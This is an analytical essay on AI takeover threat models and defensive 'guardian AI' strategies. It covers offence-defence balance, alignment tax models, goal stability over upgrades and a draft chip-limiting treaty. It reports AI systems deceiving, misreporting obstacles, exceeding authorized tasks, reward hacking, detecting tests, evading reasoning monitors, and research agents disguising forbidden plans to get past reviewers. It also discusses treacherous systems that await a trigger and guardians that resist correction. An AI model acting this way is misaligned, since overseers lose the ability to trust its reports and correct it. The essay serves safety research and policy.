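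A misaligned AI could also exploit existing weapons. Commenting on Barten and Martin's study, Herd recommended Byrnes's essay for its discussion of the nuclear weapons that states already have, which Herd sees as the biggest risk. A hostile AI might not need its own weapons if it could provoke a war between countries that have them. In a discussion of AGI safety, Max Ra listed wars, pandemics and blackouts among the things an out-of-control AGI could cause. Such an AGI could also steal resources and manipulate people by lying, and it would not have to coordinate different groups of humans.

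Barten and Martin rate the balance in six areas. They call the ratings speculative, and they used AI to help write parts of the study, so the table is best read as a list of possibilities.

| Area | Who has the advantage now | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Faster detection, and countermeasures from many separate sites |
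| Computer security | Attackers, moderately | Automated discovery and use of software flaws | Automatic repairs, and mathematical proofs that code is secure |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Propaganda on a large scale | Tools for verifying information |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments aimed at one person's weaknesses | Advisers that spot manipulation |
| Physical security | Depends on the setting | New weapons and better drones | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure and faster responses |
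| Control of markets | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways to gather resources | Aligned systems that occupy markets first |

The last row shows how the law can favour attackers. Aligned systems could outcompete hostile ones in legal business, leaving them less to earn. But aligned systems could not compete in the markets for stolen goods or hacked accounts, and an AI might need only a small income to become dangerous. A defensive AI acts for people and organizations that have to obey the law, while a hostile one can break into any server it can reach. If a hostile AI could take over without breaking any law, perhaps by manipulation alone, the police might have no grounds to stop it.

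Obeying the law may also give a defender public money, staff, credibility and the help of the authorities, none of which a fugitive AI can count on. Governments can also pass emergency laws to loosen these limits, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could themselves threaten citizens, and would be hard to pass unless the public already understood the danger. Legal limits therefore seem most harmful in a fast attack, when nobody has time to change them. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by agreeing beforehand on what a guardian may do in an emergency.

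People would have to trust a guardian AI before letting it defend them. To stop a sudden attack, it might need permanent access to private networks, the ability to disconnect them without asking, and perhaps weapons. A misaligned AI pretending to be a guardian would ask for the same powers. People who can't tell the two apart have good reason to refuse, even if the AI is aligned. Better ways to verify alignment would therefore strengthen the defence.

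### One lost domain can be enough

Barten and Martin express the attacker's advantage as a "single domain theorem". Attackers defeat the whole defence if they can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. For example, a guardian with perfect computer security still fails if a hostile AI can kill everyone with a pathogen.

The theorem is nearly true by definition, but it is uncertain whether any such domain exists and how good an AI would have to be at it. Barten and Martin suggest hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and new science as candidates, and think an extremely deadly biological weapon might plausibly be enough. A defender would have to show that none of these could lead to a takeover, including technologies that nobody has invented yet. A civilization can also fail to mount a defence that is possible in principle. In 1825, people could not have deflected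 an asteroid heading for Earth, although the laws of physics allow a more advanced society to do so.

Small chances of failure also add up. Suppose each attack tests the defence in five domains, a loss in any one of them would be fatal, and the defence has an independent 99% chance of holding in each. Its chance of surviving one attack is 0.99^5, or about 95%. Its chance of surviving twenty independent attacks is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of surviving a thousand such attacks, it would need to hold about 99.998% of the time in each domain. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

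Several layers of defence can greatly improve the odds. Barten and Martin recommend the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer has holes but the next layer covers them. If each domain had three independent layers that each stopped 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand would get through in that domain. The chance of surviving all twenty attacks would rise from 37% to about 90%.

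But the layers may share a weakness. LogiCore-7 passes both its developers' tests and their later checks by behaving as a well-aligned system would. If 1% of attacks get past all three layers through some common flaw, the chance of surviving twenty attacks falls back to about 33%, and adding more layers of the same sort will hardly help. Defenders would do better to use methods that fail for different reasons, such as physical limits on what an AI can reach and monitors that do not rely on the AI's own account of its actions.

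The assumption that every attack is equally likely to succeed may be too pessimistic, because defenders can repair a weakness once they have seen it. If the chance of a fatal breach started at about 5% and halved after each attack, the chance of surviving every future attack would be about 90%. But attackers also learn, and their next system may be more capable than the last.

### A head start in resources

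The opposing view is that a guardian with a long enough head start could gather too many resources for a later AI to defeat it. An aligned AI that could do research and run industry and security forces could develop its technology as far as possible, then build an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A later AI might match its technology but would have far fewer factories, computers and machines. This expansion would not take territory from any country, but it might violate the Outer Space Treaty unless governments revised it.

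Wealth on that scale could make up for many of the attacker's natural advantages. People could defend against biological weapons with physical barriers, detectors and sterilization. A rich defender would probably find any software flaw that a poor attacker could find, and could fix it first. Millions of drones and interceptors for every attempted attack might stop even nuclear missiles. People could also spread out through space, so that no single disaster would reach them all.

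A small group might still find a weapon that could destroy a much larger and richer civilization, perhaps a process that makes the vacuum of space collapse. Optimists reply that the larger civilization would do more research, so it would discover the danger first and could negotiate a ban on the weapon or safely enforce one. On this view, a world that had solved alignment would not need a permanent ban on building AI. Most of the case for such a ban comes from doubt that anyone will be able to trust an AI with that much power.

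In a simple model, a guardian AI's capacity doubles every year and it starts five years before its rival. The guardian will have 2^5, or 32, times the rival's capacity when the rival appears, and it will keep that ratio as long as both double at the same rate. A catastrophic attack can still get through if defending takes far more resources than attacking. If stopping an attack takes ten times the resources needed to launch it, the guardian could hold off three such rivals at once, but not four. If it takes a hundred times the resources, the guardian could not hold off even one.

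The lead can also shrink. A rival that doubled every six months would catch up in five years. It might grow faster because its owner, like the ruthless owners in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, was more willing to take risks, or because it had a better design. It could also steal capacity from the guardian. If it took a tenth on the day it appeared, the guardian's lead would fall at once from 32:1 to about 7:1. A guardian is therefore most likely to keep its lead if it can detect fast growth early and has excellent computer security.

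An intent-aligned AI would build factories in space only if its human principals wanted it to. Such a powerful and alien industry would frighten many people, even if a company assured them that the AI shared their values. A democratic government might need years to win them over, and hostile AI might appear before then. An AI might also become able to take over the world before any AI could build much industry in space, in which case the wealth needed for protection would come too late.

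Advocates of the resource lead have a partial answer. Growth this fast could let one country safely disarm its rivals, so once it became possible, leaders would have to strike a verifiable deal to hold back or expand quickly themselves. This makes it less likely that every government will choose not to expand out of caution. But a rush to expand could cause the war that the guardian was supposed to prevent, and a deal to hold back would remove the lead.

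### How far a guardian would have to expand

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that if the guardian stayed on Earth, a hostile AI that escaped into space could use the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or direct a large enough meteorite at Earth. Companies and armies might not have the authority to colonize space, and their leaders might not want to. The essay proposes a "minimum viable defense theorem", which holds that if whoever mobilizes enough resources can gain a decisive advantage, defenders must mobilize enough to beat any weapon that others could build from the remaining resources. Similarly, if scientific discoveries can yield decisive weapons, defenders must make enough discoveries of their own to withstand anything that others might invent.

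A commenter thought Earth would have the advantage at first, because structures in space are fragile. A projectile that took few resources to make could wreck a vast, thin laser long before the laser had been useful enough to justify building it. The author tended to agree, but answered that the hostile AI could move further away and gather more resources before attacking. Both could be right about different periods. A young colony would be easy to destroy if defenders knew where it was, so the danger comes mostly from one that goes unnoticed for a long time.

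Thiessen makes a similar argument about a single house. An AI that guards someone's home cannot just wait for an attack, because another AI might cut off the electricity or destroy its processor with a laser. To be safe, it would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house, perhaps all of it. Householders don't need to control the power station because they share police, courts and public utilities with their neighbours. AI systems might share protection in the same way, but somebody would still have to guard everywhere an attack could come from.

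These arguments weaken the idea that standing defence is a mild alternative to a pivotal act. A guardian might not have to use all resources itself if it could reliably stop hostile systems from reaching them. For example, it could inspect every rocket launch instead of filling the solar system with its own factories. But inspecting everything would also take far-reaching powers, so the guardian would need either a great deal of industry or extensive control over other people's.

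### Copying the attacker's strategy

Humans might not need a head start if aligned AI could do for them whatever misaligned AI does for itself. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If humans divide into 99 groups that each control 1%, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry humans should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

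The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, but both players cannot win. Christiano's looser version assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence lets people decide later what to do with it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

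The assumption works best for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable investment, an aligned AI can make the same investment and put the money into its owner's account, without needing a complete theory of human values. Christiano considers this one reason for optimism about alignment, because researchers would only have to make AI that competes well and leaves people in control of the proceeds.

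He also lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not know how to build aligned AI that is as capable as the unaligned kind. A guardian already assumes success there, but several of the other problems would remain:

- Human fragility. People need food, air and a living environment, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten them with a plague and they cannot threaten it in the same way. Christiano thinks that storing humans and reviving them later would work as a last resort, although most people would hate it.
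- Persuasion. If a guardian does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all conversation, but few would agree to live like that.
- Threats. A small group that is willing to destroy the world can demand half of it. A majority that wants the world to survive cannot copy this strategy.
- Coordination. Unaligned AIs with simple, explicit goals might merge their efforts easily while humans were still arguing about how to share power.
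- Other priorities. People spend most of their resources on living well. If an AI with 1% of the resources devotes them all to the future, and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI will make up about 9% of the total effort.

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He adds that a large majority can also stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying its strategy. Holding 99% of the world's resources would be enough to stop an investor or a politician. A single catastrophic attack is harder to answer, because humans cannot respond to a successful pandemic by making one of their own, and a 99% share of influence does not help them if the attack has killed them. The argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that competes for wealth and influence than against one that can destroy its opponents.

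One commenter agreed that if humans had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and didn't fight among themselves, they would probably keep those resources. The commenter was less sure how humanity would get into that position, because in the scenarios people usually worry about, unaligned AI takes most of the resources before anyone has solved alignment. The assumption that humans already have these advantages fits better when a careless or malicious builder creates a misaligned system in a world with many aligned ones, which is the situation a guardian would face.

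Another commenter, Wei Dai, saw a conflict between competing and respecting human wishes. He argued that people make mistakes a ruthless planner would avoid, and that they may be unable to understand the attacker's most complex plans, let alone copy them. An aligned AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes, which unaligned AIs can exploit. Christiano answered that users need not approve each detail. They could ask an AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it, or to acquire influence that they can use later. Wei Dai countered that Christiano's earlier work had described much narrower requests, such as arranging an appointment. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow requests to show that AI would be safe and broad ones to show that it would be competitive.

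Christiano explained that he meant what users would want on reflection, as judged with help from an even smarter AI. A guardian could then act on plans that its owners could not have worked out themselves, but the owners would have to rely on its judgement of what they would want, often when they could not check it. A guardian that waits for its owners to understand each move is easier to supervise but will be slower than an unsupervised attacker.

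### Building defences early

People could try to shift the offence-defence balance towards defenders before a dangerous AI appears. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for deliberately favouring technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. Barten and Martin suggest similar measures, including watching for new pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA, proving that important software is free of certain flaws, and protecting power grids and data centres.

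Much of this would be worth doing even if no AI ever went out of control, because it would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. It does not require an unusually powerful guardian or complete trust in one, and countries can pursue it without first agreeing on a treaty, so it is easier to start than most other plans for lasting security. However, Barten and Martin point out that these fields already have experts, who will use AI wherever they find it helpful. Newcomers worried about AI may therefore add less than they hope, and might contribute more by working on problems that matter mainly for AI, such as how to stop several systems from secretly cooperating.

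In comments on the study, Herd argues that such defences would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than any human, so they would add only months or years of safety. That time could still be valuable if people used it to solve alignment or agree on limits. The defences might also last longer than he expects if aligned AI kept improving them and stayed ahead of hostile systems. His argument is strongest if a hostile system suddenly becomes much more capable than the best guardian.

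Byrnes thinks the only feasible solutions may be extreme. People might forcibly prevent the creation of all AGIs, or build a massive defence against them after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. They might also rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, which people could no longer correct or shut down. Such a guardian could respond to an attack without waiting for permission, but nobody could fix its values if its makers had got them wrong. Byrnes considers all these measures unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively and partly because an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

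## Building a guardian AI that is strong enough and stays trustworthy

Most methods of keeping an AI safe also make it weaker, because they limit what it can understand, what it can reach, or how long it can act without asking someone. An AI that drafts contracts can work well under such limits, but a guardian has to defeat systems whose builders may have imposed none. It also has to stay on humanity's side for as long as the danger lasts, which could be centuries.

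### Four restrictions that could lose the fight

Dynomight considers four common restrictions and thinks that a guardian under any one of them would lose to an AI without it.

- Limited capability. Developers might hold the guardian's intelligence below a level at which they could no longer understand or overpower it. A rival with no such ceiling would outsmart it, for example with an attack that the guardian was unable to foresee.
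- Order-following only. A guardian that pursues no goals of its own does nothing between orders. If its operators take an hour to approve each response and the rival acts once a minute, the rival makes sixty moves for each of the guardian's.
- Question-answering only. People would have to carry out all the advice of such a system, known as an oracle. Dynomight remarks that it couldn't even beat the rival at StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time.
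- Restricted access. A guardian sealed inside an isolated computer cannot stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes somewhere else.

These examples assume that the two systems are otherwise about equal and that the fight has already begun. An oracle could still be very useful earlier, for instance by helping inspectors find a hidden data centre. The restrictions do the most harm in a fast attack, when people have no time to make up for what the guardian can't do.

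The guardian's makers might therefore remove its restrictions. Dynomight imagines a guardian that controls every weapons system, monitors the living world, and can release its own virus to counter an engineered plague. Its makers would have to keep it safe in some other way, perhaps by having a weaker AI supervise it or by making its reasoning readable. But if those methods make it slower or less well informed, a rival built without them could still win.

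Dynomight sees three ways a guardian AI could remain strong enough. It could enforce a ban on anyone else building AI. It could have such a long lead that nobody ever catches up. Or the most capable safe AI might turn out to be as capable as any unsafe AI. How plausible the last two are depends on the size of the alignment tax.

### How large an alignment tax a lead can absorb

The alignment tax is the cost of making an AI system aligned. It ranges from zero, in the best case, to what the Alignment Forum entry *alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and none. The entry credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses: companies and governments can become willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it by making capable algorithms easier to align.

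A guardian's makers can choose to give up some of its capacity for alignment, but they cannot make a careless rival do the same, so the guardian's lead has to cover the loss. In the earlier model, in which capacity doubles every year, a guardian with a lead of *L* years has 2^*L* times its rival's capacity. If alignment reduces the guardian's capacity by a fraction *f*, it stays ahead as long as *f* is less than 1 − 2^(−*L*).

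In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives some idea of how long a lead might be, envisioning ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own lead. The table applies the model to leads of these lengths. Its last column assumes that alignment does not weaken the guardian at first but slows its later growth to 0.9 doublings a year.

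| Lead | Largest loss that leaves the guardian level with its rival | Largest loss if defending takes ten times the resources of attacking | Time until the rival catches up if the guardian grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11% | Fails even with no loss | 20 months |
| 9 months | 41% | Fails even with no loss | 7.5 years |
| 3 years | 88% | Fails even with no loss | 30 years |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 99% | 100 years |

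A long lead can offset a very large one-off loss of capacity, but even a small permanent reduction in growth rate eventually erases any lead. Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more. If capacity doubled every four months, a nine-month lead could offset a loss of 79% instead of 41%.

Delay is also part of the alignment tax. A company that spends six months of a nine-month lead on alignment has three months left, which can absorb a further loss of only 16%. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. The company would use most of its lead to pause for safety work, and save the rest so that its AIs could proceed carefully afterwards. If the tax stayed high, competitors in a hurry would refuse to adopt the company's methods and could overtake it. The planners accept that a takeover by misaligned AI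 is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan.

The safety tax may change as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, measures it as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability. Some safety problems have lasting solutions, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, like computer security, need continual work because each advance opens new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for most technologies to peak while people are still discovering how to make them safe, then settle at a steady long-run level. Keeping a technology safe should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but would take very serious coordination if safety ever needed a thousand times as much money as capability. He thinks the tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A guardian's lead has to last through that peak,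 and the long-run tax then determines whether its growth is permanently slower.

Part of the tax may come from the way AI models store what they learn. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) treats a model's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. It ranges from 0, where developers can improve safety without changing any capability, to 1, where every gain in safety changes some capability. If training can move the model by at most a distance *B*, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is *B*√(1 − τ). This is 90% of the gain possible when capabilities are allowed to change if τ is 0.19, but only half if τ is 0.75.

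Young then divides τ into two parts. One is overlap that arises only because the model squeezes many concepts into too few dimensions, and it shrinks as models get larger unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. The other reflects real connections between safety and capability in the data, and it remains at any model size. Researchers could tell the two apart by plotting the tax on each task against model size. This prediction makes the theory useful, but the theory covers only small changes to a model's internal state. Waiting for human approval also slows a guardian, and a larger model would have to wait just as long.

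*can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for the small share of tasks, under 1%, that carry a catastrophic risk. If these agents cost twenty times as much and handled 1% of tasks, total costs would rise by only 19%. This responds well to the worry that competition will drive careful companies out of business. The proposal helps a guardian AI less, because much of a guardian's work would be dangerous.

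### Obedience or good values

A guardian's makers also have to decide whose judgement it follows. An obedient, or intent-aligned, guardian waits for its operators' approval when it isn't sure, and they can stop and retrain it when it makes a mistake. But it inherits their faults, and anyone who deceives, threatens or replaces them gains control of its powers. The operators will also change many times over the guardian's life. If a new leader takes charge every four years and each has a 2% chance of seriously abusing the guardian, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% over a century and over 99% over a thousand years.

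A value-aligned guardian could act immediately and refuse a monstrous order. But its makers would have to get its values right before giving it power, because it might treat any later attempt to change them as an attack on whatever it was protecting. Suppose they have a 10% chance of getting the values wrong, and the values never drift. For about the first twenty years, an obedient guardian under the leaders just described is less likely to have gone wrong than the value-aligned one, but after that it is more likely to have done so. A value-aligned guardian with the wrong values would be the worse failure, because people might recover from an abusive leader but probably could not remove a superhuman guardian that controlled the weapons.

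The ai2040 planners expect companies to keep people in charge for too long because of a misplaced desire to stay involved. Eventually events would move too fast for anyone to follow, and the AIs would be making the decisions anyway. The planners prefer a deliberate handover to AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation of successors better in all three respects. These AIs would need to be more than obedient, because they would have to make good decisions that nobody had time to check.

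For attacks that somebody has foreseen, operators could avoid some of the delay by approving responses in advance, such as disconnecting any data centre that is attacking a power grid, and reviewing each case afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A guardian designed this way would remain correctable without answering to any one leader, but it would need a way to recognize when an attacker had rigged a vote or a hostile AI had manipulated the voters.

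### Five legal forms

What a guardian may lawfully do depends on who runs it. The 2025 offence-defence study that introduced LogiCore-7, the hypothetical rogue logistics AI, assumes that every AI has an owner responsible for its actions. It distinguishes five forms a guardian could take.

| Form | What it may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | Has few legal options outside its clients' own servers |
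| Police | Use wider public powers against an AI that has broken the law | Must wait for a crime, and has no authority outside its own state |
| Army | Act against a foreign enemy without following that country's law | Must obey the law of war, and normally may not act against its own citizens or their AIs |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Could start a conflict if anyone discovers them |
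| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allows, having taken over the functions of the state as a close adviser to its chief executive | May need a democratic mandate of its own if it does not answer to political leaders |

Suppose a hostile AI legally rents servers in a foreign country and gains power there by persuasion alone. A security company would have no client under attack. The police would have no crime to investigate and no authority in that country. An army could destroy the data centre, but that might start a war. A security service could secretly sabotage it, but might be found out. A sovereign guardian could choose between these methods, but the foreign country would have no reason to accept its authority.

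The first four forms would have to obey a country's political leaders, so they would have the weaknesses of any obedient guardian. Only the sovereign form allows an AI to act on its own values, and nobody knows whether citizens would accept such an AI. A guardian also can't simply ignore inconvenient laws, because the more powerful it was, the more its lawbreaking would alarm people. The study describes an extreme case in which the backlash was so great that the guardian would have to take over the world to break the law even slightly. A company that built an aligned AI might therefore do better to transfer it to a government, which has more legal freedom to act against dangerous systems.

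### Keeping the same goals through centuries of upgrades

A guardian might start with good goals and lose them later. Finnveden and colleagues argue, however, that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Their examples include a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is similar to a guardian's job.

The institution would first need a record of its goals that covered new situations. A written text leaves too much out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a modern technology. But an AI could discuss a huge number of difficult cases with the institution's founders, and their successors could start up an unchanged copy of the AI whenever they needed a ruling.

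Digital error correction would keep the record exact. The simplest method is to store several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Each further pair of copies reduces the risk by a factor of about thirty. If the institution also kept copies all over the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

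Perfect storage would not prevent every change, because a guardian has to learn about the world and its values might shift as it learns. Error correction would preserve the new values just as faithfully as the old ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several further precautions:

- Reset AIs often to a state that the institution has already tested thoroughly.
- Have copies with less experience supervise those with more, since whatever changed the experienced ones may not have affected them.
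- Give important decisions to several fresh copies, tell each of them the facts in a different order, and investigate if they disagree.
- Give an earlier version an honest summary of what a later one wants, and treat a strong objection as a sign of drift.

If the copies still could not agree, the institution could choose an imperfect but clearly not catastrophic option and avoid the subject in future. A very cautious institution might stop all philosophical or technological progress to avoid questions its founders never considered.

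Before an upgrade, the existing AIs would test their successor in simulated crises and examine its internal workings. If the testers were at least as capable as the successor, they should be able to spot any flaw in the simulations that would let it recognize a test. If the successor had to be more capable, the institution could make it only slightly better than its testers, then use many fast testers to check each of its decisions. A treacherous system could still behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to verify but extremely hard to find. The institution could supervise the AI closely whenever it met something so unusual, or look for the hidden plan inside it.

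Small errors matter over many upgrades. If a guardian has one upgrade a year for 500 years, each upgrade must have about a 99.98% chance of preserving its goals for them to have a 90% chance of surviving all 500. Comparing every successor with the original, instead of with the version just before it, would stop small changes from building up unnoticed. But the original might eventually be unable to understand a much more advanced successor, and the institution would then have to rely on a chain of intermediate versions again.

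Voting among copies of the guardian AI removes random errors, but it can't remove a flaw that all the copies share, because they will all vote the same way. The copies would also preserve any mistake in the founders' values, which is the moral danger of lock-in.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of change, though they know of no convincing objection to complete stability. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth and is willing to give up growth and new technology.

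They also assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It can then prevent anyone from using unaligned AI, so its own systems don't have to compete. Human-level AI would therefore be enough, and the institution can use extremely slow and expensive methods of checking it. A guardian that allows other people to build AI has none of these advantages, because it must keep upgrading to stay ahead of them and has less time to check each new version. The argument therefore gives much more support to a guardian that stops all rival projects than to one that defends the world against them as they appear.

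### How the systems of 2026 compare

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

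A guardian would face the same difficulty with much more at stake. A guardian that stopped at every obstacle would be useless in an emergency, but one that pushed through them all might exceed its authority while it controlled weapons. OpenAI found the problem before release and cancelled the launch because of it, so at least one leading company was willing to accept some alignment tax. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that the company intends to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The article also quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

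OpenAI found that its later model GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, as the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi infers that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, since the tests are becoming more misleading. That inference may be too strong, but the findings matter for plans to test a guardian's successors. Finnveden and colleagues rely on testers who can keep an AI unsure whether a situation is real, and developers seem to be getting worse at this.

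Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. When tested as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, or might change suddenly with scale.

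Outsiders have had limited means of checking this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even if current models pose a low risk, people monitor them and can still switch them off, so this is little evidence about the risk from an AI with a guardian's powers.

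Results also differ widely between developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports on the security company Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task the score should measure. In 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover only one kind of misbehaviour, but they suggest that good results at one company do not quickly become the standard everywhere.

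AI has begun to do some of the work of aligning AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The best methods reduced all ten faults, worked on a test the agents had never seen, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, so the alignment tax appears to have been small for these faults.

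The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human proposal. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A guardian would need something similar at every upgrade, with a trusted AI aligning its stronger successor. But the difference in capability was small, the early version had already received some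 alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that version's score on the same audit the researchers used to judge the result.

The agents were not entirely trustworthy themselves. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past a reviewer. None of the reported successes came from cheating, though the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

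Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. When a fault is new or very rare, an automated researcher has no measure to improve against, and faults that appear only after days of independent work would take much longer to study. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also did not test whether their corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a guardian would probably undergo in many of its upgrades.

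## Blocking creation by limiting chips, training runs and research

Under a ban on creation, governments would stop builders from getting what they need to make a capable optimizer, so no one would have to trust an AI with a guardian's powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, sets out such a ban as a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

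### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Building an AI system requires chips, data for the system to learn from, methods for turning these into a working system, and people skilled enough to use them. Removing any one of these would stop the project, but most are very hard to remove. Data and code are very easy to copy and can be sent across borders in seconds. Skilled people can move abroad, work in private or teach others.

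Chips are expensive physical objects, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and probably only two or three of its plants can make the type that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies could follow nearly every new chip from the factory to its buyer. Tracking would still have gaps, because China is developing its own supply chain and smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into the country.

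In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants to prevent both AGI and superintelligence, and also relies on controlling chips. The chapter *How to not build AGI* compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to produce. Chips are easier to govern than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can build in limits on how owners use them.

### What the draft agreement forbids

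The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which makes it a kind of capable optimizer. Since nobody can measure this ability before a system exists, the draft forbids measurable steps towards building such a system. It also treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the builder intended.

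The treaty's main limits are on training. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the builder must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, then wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The builder may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Smaller runs need no permission. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025.

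Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall those copies, so the draft limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

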